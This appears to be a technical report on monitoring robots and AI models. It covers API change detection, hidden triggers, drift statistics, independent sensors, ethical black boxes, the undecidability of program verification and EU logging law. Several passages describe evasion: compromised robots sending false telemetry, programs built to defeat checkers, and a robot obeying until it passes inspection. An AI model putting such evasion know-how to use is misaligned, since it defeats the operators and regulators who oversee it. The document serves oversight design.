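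Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that one short piece of text was enough to detect a change in a model. They sent the letter "x" to a model and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because other users' requests run on the same hardware. The researchers therefore compared averages from before and after a possible change, and used a permutation test to decide whether the difference was too large to be due to chance.

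A small example shows how a permutation test works. Suppose the logarithm of one word's probability was −1.18, −1.20 and −1.22 before the suspected change, and −1.29, −1.30 and −1.31 after it. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide the six numbers into two groups of three, and only the real division and its mirror image produce a difference that large. Chance alone would produce the result 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence. With ten measurements on each side and again no overlap between the groups, the probability would fall to about 1 in 92,000.

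The method detected changes as small as a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year for each model, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods. Changes made with adapters were difficult for every method to detect. The researchers also tracked 189 commercial AI services for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 services from one provider, Fireworks, in a combined 4.1 years of tracking.

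*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers. Most other methods also need the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, reveal them. The method uses questions to which two first words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model's weights can change which one it favours. In tests on 131 services, it cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only answers. The paper illustrates the need for such checks with a 2025 fault at Anthropic that degraded up to 16% of requests to one model and went undetected for weeks.

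Such a comparison might reveal a hidden trigger that someone inserts after approval, even if the robot behaves normally, because retraining usually shifts many of a model's weights and therefore its probabilities. It would not reveal a trigger that was already in the model when the overseer collected the first answers. It also would not reveal the owner's half-metre setting, because the safety controller, not the AI model, reads that setting.

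A difference in behaviour does not show its cause. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's answers changed with the software used to run it, although the weights stayed the same. The manufacturer might therefore trigger an alarm just by installing faster software. To find out what has changed, an overseer could use the method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). One AI model reads pairs of answers, typically 20, and describes a possible difference in plain words, for example that the new version mentions people less often. A second model then scores new answers against that description without knowing which version wrote them. If its scores distinguish the two versions, the description probably reflects a real difference.

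### Adding up small changes in speed

A robot's behaviour can drift for weeks without breaking a limit. If the humanoid's person detector gradually takes longer to report people, the robot brakes later and its average speed near people rises, though it may stay below the limit of 0.3 metres per second for some time. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a standard method for detecting such drift by adding up small deviations that would be insignificant on their own.

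Suppose the humanoid normally passes people at an average of 0.22 metres per second, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 0.24. After each pass, the operator subtracts 0.23, the midpoint, from the measured speed and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero so that a long period of good behaviour cannot hide a later change. The operator investigates when the total exceeds 0.10. In this example, the detector begins to deteriorate after the third pass.

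| Pass | Speed (m/s) | Speed minus 0.23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.24 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.26 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.24 | +0.01 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.25 | +0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | +0.04 | **0.12** |

The alarm comes at the tenth pass, although the robot never exceeded 0.27. A simple speed limit would have detected nothing.

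The threshold determines how often robots that are working normally set off alarms. If speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.10 detects the rise after about 10 passes but gives a false alarm roughly every 930 passes. With 60,000 passes a day, the warehouse would have about 65 false alarms daily. Raising the threshold to 0.16 would cut these to about three but lengthen detection to about 16 passes, which is clearly worth the delay for a slow drift.

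Operators can apply the same calculation to other signals. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests several that may indicate a shrinking safety margin, including repeated replanning, a weaker grip and more frequent interventions by a safety filter. As with a model's answers, CUSUM detects a change but not its cause, so an increase in the humanoid's speed could come from changed rules or from new flooring.

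### Ten altered robots among ten thousand

False alarms become a serious problem when altered robots are rare. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 robots in use, of which 10 have altered rules. Suppose also that a test catches 99% of altered robots and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Unaltered | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

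The test therefore produces about 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so a flagged robot has only a 9% chance of being altered. The test is still useful, because each robot's chance was 0.1% before it. But if the manufacturer automatically stopped every flagged robot, it would stop ten healthy machines for each altered one. If it ran the test every day, its staff would soon expect alarms to be false. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists this kind of overload among the ways monitoring fails.

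A second test can solve most of the problem. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 10 altered robots and only one healthy robot will fail both. But the tests have to rely on different evidence. A dirty lens that makes a healthy robot fail one camera test will probably make it fail the next. An operator could follow a suspicious speed reading with an attestation check and then a trial with a dummy, and slow the robot down in the meantime.

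The same arithmetic applies to PROTEA's figures. About half of the plans in its test set seem to be harmful. In a home where perhaps one plan in 10,000 is harmful, nearly every alarm would be false, even with the best judge in the table.

### Sensors outside the robot

Most of these methods need accurate data, which often comes from the robot itself. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed that a compromised robot can send false telemetry that looks like the record of a normal task.

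An independent sensor lets the overseer check the robot's own reports. A warehouse could put two light beams across an aisle, one metre apart. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes 0.67 seconds to travel between them, and a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds. If the robot reports 0.3 but the beams indicate 1.5, the overseer knows that something is wrong without having to trust either source completely. To hide the speed, an intruder would have to alter both systems so that their readings agree, which is difficult if they use separate networks and passwords.

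Outside sensors also help when nobody has tampered with anything. In the CUSUM example, the operator needs to know when the humanoid passes a person. If this information comes from the humanoid's own detector, the average leaves out the passes where the detector missed a worker, which are the worst ones. A ceiling sensor that detects people separately would record those passes too.

Extra sensors inside the robot are less independent. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, describes joints with two types of position sensor and a program that compares their readings to find faults. This works well for detecting a broken sensor, but an intruder who controls the computer receiving both readings could alter both. Shen and colleagues recommend that a protected part at the sensor sign each measurement as it is taken. A signature would prevent later changes to the reading, but it would not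 reveal a covered lens or a device like Autopilot Buddy.

Fixed sensors cover only the places where someone has installed them. Installing them is practical in a warehouse aisle but much harder on the public streets a delivery robot uses, so the robot's overseer may have to rely on inspections and occasional measurements.

### The ethical black box

After an accident, an investigator needs to know what the robot sensed, decided and did. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. According to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, researchers presented the standard to robotics experts and policy makers at a parliamentary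 group's roundtable.

In the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's movements. Each record has a date and time and can include sensor readings, a joint's commanded and actual positions, and a code for the robot's decision with a reason. Comparing the humanoid's commanded and actual movements could show whether a fast pass came from the software or from worn brakes.

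The draft lets a manufacturer leave out every field of operating data, including camera images, sound and decisions, except for housekeeping entries such as the robot's time and a checksum. An investigator could therefore learn almost nothing from a recorder that complies. The checksum, a number calculated from the record, can reveal accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. *SoK* describes a stronger design that seals each event in a tamper-proof device as it happens.

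When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. If the humanoid had a 30-second recorder and kept working for a minute after hitting someone, the recorder would overwrite the data from the collision. It should therefore lock the preceding records automatically when there is a collision or an emergency stop.

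*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* explains that investigators trust flight recorders because the manufacturer seals the device and an independent investigator controls when it is opened. An operator's own log lacks this independence because the operator writes it. Even an honest operator may lack the evidence, because a robot's AI model may run on another company's servers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports that investigators without full access to a system often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation, and it calls for durable logs and provable records of which version was running. A robot's recorder could store the fingerprints of its model and settings with each movement, so an investigator would know which rules applied at the time.

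### Privacy at home and at work

The data used to detect a changed rule can also contain a lot of information about people. A camera that shows whether a home robot slows down near a child also films the child. Records of each time the warehouse humanoid passed a worker show where the worker was, and a manager could use them to time the worker's breaks. Visitors and cleaners may never have agreed to be recorded.

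People may not know that monitoring is taking place, as with the Unitree G1's undisclosed transmissions. According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the robot's settings made it report its state every 300 seconds. A manufacturer could use such reports to find faults, but an owner who discovers them by accident has good reason to disconnect the robot, which would stop the reports.

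Sealing the robot's recordings until an accident makes them much less intrusive. The robot could encrypt images and conversations so that opening them requires one key from the owner and another from an independent investigator, and overwrite them after a day if there is no accident. This would prevent the owner from secretly reading what a visitor said to the robot, and the manufacturer from collecting footage to train its next model. An investigator could still recover a conversation in which a worker persuaded the robot to ignore its rule, which may be the only evidence of what happened.

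But a sealed recorder gives no warning. If the owner has switched off a rule for the night shift, or the person detector is slowly getting worse, nobody opens the recorder until someone has been hurt. Some continuous monitoring of safety functions is therefore justified, and it needs little data. The CUSUM calculation uses only one speed for each pass, which the robot or a ceiling sensor could calculate on the spot before deleting the image. The overseer would not need to know whom the robot passed or exactly when.

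In a warehouse, it is probably best to stream speeds and distances continuously, without names, and keep everything else in a sealed recorder. Staff should know what data the system collects, and the operator should not be able to use that data to assess their work. A home needs less monitoring. The robot could store its speed totals locally and send an alert only when one crosses the threshold, although an intruder who controlled the robot could suppress that alert. An owner who refuses a ceiling sensor in the living room accepts this risk. Occasional tests with a dummy would reduce it without recording anyone.

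## Why no monitor can verify every robot program

Trials with a dummy can show that a robot breaks its rule, but they cannot prove that it never will. A regulator might prefer to settle this before the robot starts work by checking its program, but no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether the robot will always obey. Engineers can still prove that a particular controller is safe, and some have.

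### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, a question known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, these properties are undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent staying within its refund limit. Another example is a robot slowing down near people.

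*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The warehouse humanoid could run this search in the background for years while slowing down correctly for everyone, and nobody could say whether it would one day pass a worker at full speed. A checker that worked for all programs would settle the conjecture by checking this one.

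Rice's theorem concerns programs that take an input and compute a result, so it does not apply directly to a robot, which repeatedly senses, plans and acts, and must produce each action in finite time. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) approaches the problem through thought experiments, including variants of the trolley problem. In one, the right decision depends on whether another agent's program will halt.

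*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) gives a more general result. Its first theorem adapts the halting problem. The proof uses a robot that runs 100 steps of a calculation in each cycle and obeys its rule unless the calculation ends. To verify that the robot will always obey, a checker would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, which no program can do for every calculation. This proof needs a robot with unlimited memory, so the paper's main theorem uses a different argument.

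### A robot that does the opposite

The main theorem is about one robot influencing another. Suppose two humanoids meet at a corner, and a worker is crouching in the aisle that the second is about to enter. The first can tell the second "wait" or "go". The rule forbids sending a robot towards a person, so "wait" obeys it and "go" breaks it.

Now suppose that someone has built a checker that is always right. It receives the sender's program, the receiver's program, the receiver's internal state and the situation the receiver faces. It then answers "yes" if the sender's instruction will obey the rule and "no" if it won't, using no more time and memory than a robot can spare. A programmer could use this checker to write a program, A, with three steps:

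1. Read the program, state and situation of the robot ahead.
2. Ask the checker whether a robot running that same program would obey the rule when sending an instruction to the robot ahead.
3. If the answer is "yes", send "go". If it is "no", send "wait".

The contradiction appears when both robots run A. The question in step 2 is then about a robot running A that sends an instruction to another robot running A, which is what the first robot is about to do.

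| Checker's answer | What the first robot sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it will obey" | "Go" | It breaks the rule, so the checker is wrong |
| "No, it won't obey" | "Wait" | It obeys the rule, so the checker is wrong |

Since both answers are wrong, the checker cannot exist. The argument works only if an inspector who asks the same question gets the same answer as the robot. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ensure this by assuming a list of exceptional situations in which the instruction depends only on the sender's program and on what the sender knows about the receiver. The robot and the inspector then give the checker identical inputs, so a deterministic checker gives both the same answer.

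The proof does not depend on how the checker works, so it rules out even a hypothetical checker that no computer could imitate. But it assumes that a robot can read the program and state of the robot it meets. Robots of different brands usually can't do this, but robots in the same fleet plausibly could, since each already holds a copy of the common program.

### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

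A checker that may answer "unknown" avoids the contradiction, because it can give that answer for A. According to *Intent-Driven Computing*, no analysis of arbitrary programs can approve only compliant programs, approve all of them, and always finish. Practical tools often give up approving every compliant program. Pérez-Acle cites the checker for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The checker admits only the programs it can prove safe.

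A checker that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that any such checker will reject. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The checker can never issue that certificate, so the program never performs the action and is safe, but the checker cannot approve it. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the rejected program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker.

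Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. When Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. Random programs in a toy language are a poor model of a humanoid's software, but the result suggests that the danger comes mainly from people who want to defeat the checker. An honest manufacturer has no reason to write A, but an intruder might write it to get an altered robot through inspection.

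### Checkers the robot cannot consult

The proof also fails if the robot cannot consult the checker, for example because the checker runs on an inspector's computer with no connection to the robot. Separating them makes a contrary program harder to write, but an algorithmic checker still can't be right about every program, because the background calculation in the first theorem doesn't need to consult it.

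A robot may not need to consult the checker in advance. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, consider an inspector who reads the robot's program, tests the robot for a finite time and then gives a verdict. A robot that learns the verdict can obey the rule until it passes and break it afterwards. Keeping the verdict secret would be difficult, because a robot working in a real warehouse can infer that it passed. Their proof also requires that an inspector who can detect a violation will detect it in every test session, which they admit is a strong condition.

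Adding randomness to the checker doesn't help much. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised algorithm that was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be turned into a deterministic algorithm that was always right, and no such deterministic algorithm can exist.

### Limits on time and memory

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann limit the checker's time and memory so that a robot can run it. Removing the limit doesn't make the checker work, because they prove that the result also holds when robots have no memory constraint.

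A limit on how long the robot's program runs makes more difference. If a regulator asks only whether a program will break a rule within eight hours, an inspector can run it for eight hours and see. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program can again run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts before time runs out. Of eight checkers tested on programs written to defeat them, only the one that simulated the full running time was right every time, while simulating half of it failed every time.

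For a robot, even the full eight-hour run would cover only one possible shift. Its actions depend on everything its sensors detect, so the inspector would have to repeat the run for every possible sequence of readings.

### Simpler programs

The most useful assumption to drop is that robot programs can be completely general. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that designers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensure that the systems always reach a final state. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an inspector could in principle check a network that does a fixed amount of computation by trying every input, which means 2ᴸ cases for L bits of input.

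This is practical only when L is small. A speed controller that receives a distance and a speed, each as a 10-bit number, has 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and a computer can try them all quickly. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible black-and-white images of just 32 by 32 pixels, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Exhaustive checking therefore works for the humanoid's safety controller but not for its person detector.

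Melo and colleagues warn that putting a checkable model in a loop, which is how AI agents work, can remove the guarantee. They suggest adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this solves the problem only for one fixed machine. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety property holds across all possible finite configurations, and checking even one configuration can take an impractical amount of computation. The objection is correct but matters less for a regulator who approves one robot model with one software version. It becomes serious if the robot can change its own configuration.

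### Blocking an action instead of predicting it

Program A defeats the checker by acting after the checker has answered. A filter on the robot's outgoing commands acts after the program. If A detects that the filter forbids "go" and sends it anyway, the filter replaces it with "wait". This creates no contradiction because the filter made no prediction. Melo and colleagues describe such a filter, which works with any model that is certain to produce an output. Runtime monitors that cap a robot's speed or refuse a task work on the same principle.

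Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to stop robots from acting unethically. That conclusion holds for a governor that has to predict what a program will do, but it seems too broad for one that examines commands the program has already produced. The harder problem for the second kind is finding a rule to apply, because nobody has written a test for "ethical" comparable to checking a speed against a limit of 0.3 metres per second.

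A filter also cannot enforce some precise rules. Pérez-Acle cites a result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that limits monitors to rules whose violations someone can recognise after a finite time. Passing a worker too fast is such a violation, but no one can tell that a robot has broken a rule to answer calls for help "eventually", because a silent robot might still answer. Requiring an answer "within 60 seconds" solves this, because the violation then happens at a definite moment.

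### Proofs about real robots

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a precise requirement. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking, in which a computer explores every state a model of the system can reach. Only 31 papers covered a robot with a learned component, and at most six of those appeared in 2024.

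A common solution is to leave the learned parts unverified and verify a small component that can override them. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, did this for a four-wheeled robot designed to inspect nuclear sites. The robot had to stop when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They wrote the stop function as a separate program with a single plan, and a model checker confirmed that whenever this program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also modelled the program that passes on movement commands and proved that, in the model, a stop request replaces every command with zero speed. In simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, the robot stopped each time it detected an obstacle that was too close.

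The proof guarantees less than the rule requires. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and a humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the sensor processing or the operating system, and the stop function used the same computer and laser scanner as the controller it supervised. An intruder who controlled that computer might bypass the stop function even though the proof was still valid. Benjumea and colleagues recommend separate hardware for a real deployment.

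Proofs like these can support an assurance case, a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) is about producing formal evidence for such arguments. An inspector would still need to check whether the model matches the delivered robot.

### Robots that rewrite their programs

The impossibility theorem applies equally to robots with fixed programs and robots that rewrite their own code, because a fixed program can imitate a self-rewriting one. It stores the current code as data, runs it line by line and edits it when it reaches an instruction to change the code. An overseer therefore has to hash the stored code as well as the program that runs it, because that program stays the same when the stored code changes.

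When a robot modifies its own program, a safety proof for the old program does not cover the new one, so an approval based on that proof lasts only until the change. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a procedure that turns each program into its successor. If the procedure makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status will stay the same. The proof of this result applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

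Gumbau Mezquita also claims that this remains undecidable even when the old version is known to be safe, and that therefore only a system that has stopped changing can stay certified. This does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update makes every program answer at most one input. Anyone who knows that the old version was safe therefore knows that the new one is not.

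An overseer who knows what an update can change may thus be able to judge it. If the humanoid cannot alter its safety controller or the controller's sensor, the proof about the controller still holds. If it can rewrite the controller, each new version needs its own proof before it runs. The Gödel machine requires a proof before each rewrite, but it must forgo any change it cannot prove is an improvement.

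### Writing a requirement that someone can check

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, not how their files are written. A hash comparison can always show whether a file has changed, even though no method can determine for every program whether it will always obey. Regulators who want a definite answer should therefore account for this difference when wording requirements.

| Requirement | What an inspector can establish for an arbitrary program |
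|---|---|
| The robot never passes a person at more than 0.3 metres per second | A violation, once it happens, but not that every compliant program will always comply |
| The robot eventually answers every call for help | In general, neither compliance nor violation |
| The robot sends a signed report of its software before it first moves | Compliance, as soon as the report arrives |
| The safety controller's files match the approved ones | Compliance or violation, by comparing hashes |

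Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a robot can meet by visibly doing something, such as sending the signed report, because nothing it does later can undo the evidence. But a robot could send a perfect report and then run someone over, so a regulator also needs the first requirement in the table. For that requirement, the regulator could require a separate controller that blocks excessive speed, a proof from the manufacturer that the controller's logic is correct, and physical tests of its sensor and brakes. If the inspector's tool returned "unknown", the robot would not be approved.

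This would reject some safe designs, and it would give manufacturers a reason to keep their safety controllers simple enough to check. The regulator could also ask anyone selling a tool that verifies robots which programs it rejects or leaves undecided. Any claim that the tool gives a correct verdict on every program is false.

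## What the law makes robots record

A regulator who cannot prove in advance that a robot will always obey its rules needs a record of changes to them. From 20 January 2027, new robots in the European Union will have to keep such a record. The requirements are in Annex III of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, mainly in sections 1.1.9 ("protection against corruption") and 1.2.1 (control systems). Corruption here means accidental or unauthorised changes to software or data that could make a machine dangerous.

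Robots placed on the EU market under the old directive before that date do not need the new records. A humanoid that a warehouse buys in December 2026 could therefore work for ten years without them, unless someone modifies it so heavily that the law treats it as a new machine.

### Evidence of every intervention

Section 1.1.9 sets out five duties:

1. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
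2. The manufacturer must protect hardware that gives access to safety-critical software, and the robot must collect evidence of any intervention in that hardware.
3. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data on which the robot's compliance depends.
4. The robot must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make this information easily accessible at all times.
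5. The robot must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration.

The evidence must cover "legitimate or illegitimate" interventions, which is sensible because a robot often can't tell them apart. If the warehouse owner uses a valid password to cut the slowing distance to half a metre, the robot has to record the change as it would an intruder's.

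The third duty clearly covers the two-metre setting. If the rule were written only in the AI model's prompt, the duty would cover the prompt too, and arguably the robot's memory, since the note about orange vests can cancel the rule. A file that the robot rewrites every day is hard to protect, so manufacturers have a good reason to put the rule in the safety controller.

The fourth duty is weaker than remote attestation because the robot must report which software it runs but does not have to prove it.

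### Changes the robot must prevent

Under section 1.2.1(d), the manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. The Regulation then prohibits changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to hazardous situations. This also applies "during the machinery or related product learning phase". A later passage in the same section says that such changes "shall be prevented", so a warning in the manual is not enough and the warehouse humanoid has to refuse the half-metre setting.

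Point (d) refers to "settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators, which could mean that it protects only rules that the robot or an operator created. The later passage has a comma before "generated", so there the word describes the changes. That reading makes more sense, because the other would leave the manufacturer's own two-metre rule unprotected.

Three further duties apply to robots with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, it must record data on its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, none of these duties apply to a humanoid whose person detector is fixed at delivery. The dispute over that term therefore also affects whether an investigator will find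 a record of the detector's decisions.

Outside inspections of a detector that does keep learning will be infrequent. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the validity of a type-examination certificate, which a notified body issues after examining a design, to five years. A detector that updated itself every night could go through more than 1,800 versions in that time. The Regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should show that none of them will be hazardous. Manufacturers can avoid this problem by preventing the learning software from affecting the safety functions.

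### Two records with different lifetimes

The Regulation requires two kinds of record.

| Record | Robots that must keep it | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing log | All robots under the Regulation | Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software loaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Decision data | Robots with self-evolving behaviour | Data on how software-based safety systems reached their decisions | One year after collection |

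If the manufacturer of the warehouse humanoid installs an update on 1 March 2027, the log entry must be kept until 1 March 2032. A robot may work for longer than five years, so if the update contained a rare fault that injured someone in 2033, the entry could already be gone. Decision data are kept for a much shorter time, so an investigator might not be able to compare the detector's present decisions with those from before a slow decline began.

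The Regulation does not specify how detailed the decision data must be. A humanoid that passes people 200 times a day does so 73,000 times a year. One kilobyte per pass is enough to record the distance, the speed and the detector's output, and adds up to 73 megabytes a year. Adding a one-megabyte image to each record would bring the total to about 73 gigabytes. A robot could store either amount cheaply. The images would also show a year of movements by the people working around it, but an image may be the only way to find out why the detector missed someone.

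### Records that wait for a request

Robots keep both records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority. The authority therefore needs grounds before it can see either record. Nobody has to send it the log unasked, and the Regulation does not require an alarm when a safety setting changes. Suppose the warehouse owner gets around the lock in February and the robot injures someone in June. The log could help the authority find the cause in July, but the authority would have had no warning before the injury.

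A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots do not conform to the Regulation must correct them immediately, and must inform the authorities if there is a risk to people. But the Regulation does not require manufacturers to read the logs, and one that never reads them is less likely to discover that its robots do not conform. An authority can request source code or programming logic if it needs them to check compliance.

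A strict reading of "exclusively" would prevent a warehouse's safety officer or an injured worker from using the log. Section 1.1.9 doesn't restrict its evidence this way, so a manufacturer could reasonably give the owner and staff access to it. The restriction protects workers' privacy when it applies to decision data, but it is much harder to justify for a record showing that someone changed a speed limit.

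Authorities may not make many requests. In the draft minutes of its April 2026 meeting with machinery experts, the European Commission lists under-resourced market surveillance authorities among the main weaknesses of the current system. To help them use their time better, the robot could automatically send an inspector a signed fingerprint of the new version whenever a safety setting or safety program changed. The message would contain no personal data. An unfamiliar fingerprint would give the authority grounds to request the full log.

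The Regulation's penalties also apply only to economic operators, meaning manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. A warehouse owner who bypasses a lock counts as one only if the change is substantial enough to make the owner a manufacturer in law. Otherwise, any penalty must come from other laws, such as national rules on workplace safety.

### Robots outside the Regulation

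The Regulation exempts several kinds of robot from these duties. It excludes motor vehicles that fall under EU vehicle approval law, such as self-driving cars, but covers machinery mounted on them, such as a robotic arm on a truck. It also excludes weapons, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. The police exclusion depends on what the machine was designed for, so an ordinary Go2 robot dog is still covered if a police force buys it.

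The hardest case is a humanoid for the home. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so it is excluded if it counts as a household appliance. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), which interprets the same exclusion in the old law, describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. It does not count electric garden machinery or power tools for home repairs as household appliances.

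A humanoid sold only to load dishwashers and fold laundry might therefore be exempt. A general-purpose humanoid is probably machinery, because carrying furniture and repairing shelves goes beyond housekeeping, and a robot sold to both families and warehouses is not intended only for domestic use. But a manufacturer that wants to avoid the Regulation has a reason to advertise its robot as a cleaning appliance. If an authority accepted that description, the robot would need neither the tracing log nor the lock on its safety settings.

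The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of products with digital elements, would cover a home humanoid in either case. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

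Such reports could reach an authority long before it had grounds to request a robot's log, but they cover only security problems, not every change to a rule. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Discovering the Shark vacuum flaw would probably not have triggered a report, because there was no public evidence that criminals had used it. An owner who removes a speed limit, or a robot that learns to ignore one, would not normally trigger a report either.

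From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require products to record relevant internal activity, including changes to data and functions, but users must be able to opt out. This protects privacy at home, but an owner who wants to remove a humanoid's speed limit could first switch off the recording. The Machinery Regulation does not give owners an opt-out for the tracing log.

### The planned standard EN 50742

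*Safety of machinery* (2026) is a draft harmonised standard for protection against corruption, which will be numbered EN 50742. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, sent it out for comment in December 2025. Manufacturers can choose between two approaches. Approach A sets requirements written for machine builders. Approach B relies on IEC 62443, an existing series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, and suits companies that already use it.

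Under approach A, the manufacturer gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3, based on how badly someone could be hurt and how easily an attack could succeed. The manufacturer may not choose a lower level on the grounds that nobody would want to attack its robot.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | An attack is possible only in very specific circumstances | An attack has a reasonable chance of occurring | An attack is highly likely, for example through the internet |
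| Who may change safety software | Authenticated, authorised users | Authenticated, authorised users | Individually identified users with specific privileges |
| Checking stored software | At start-up | At start-up and periodically | At start-up and periodically, by cryptographic methods |
| Checking new software | No requirement | Digital signature or equivalent | Digital signature |
| Starting the robot | Checks on the start-up process | Checks on the start-up process | Secure boot |

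Level 0 is for completely isolated safety systems and adds no requirements. The warehouse humanoid receives commands and updates through a network, so its speed limit would probably need level 3 if that network is connected to the internet. Unlike level 3, levels 1 and 2 allow simple checksums for stored software, and an intruder who edits a file can recalculate its checksum.

The draft's definition of an intervention includes changes to safety settings, safety software and calibration data, so a false correction factor for a depth camera would leave a trace in the log. At minimum, the log must show each intervention's type and a time or counter that places it in sequence, and it must record its own deletion. An entry for the owner's change could therefore read "safety setting changed, 3 February, 14:10", without naming the person or giving the old and new distances. An investigator would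 still have to find out what had changed. The log must also identify each software version, but it does not have to contain copies of the software.

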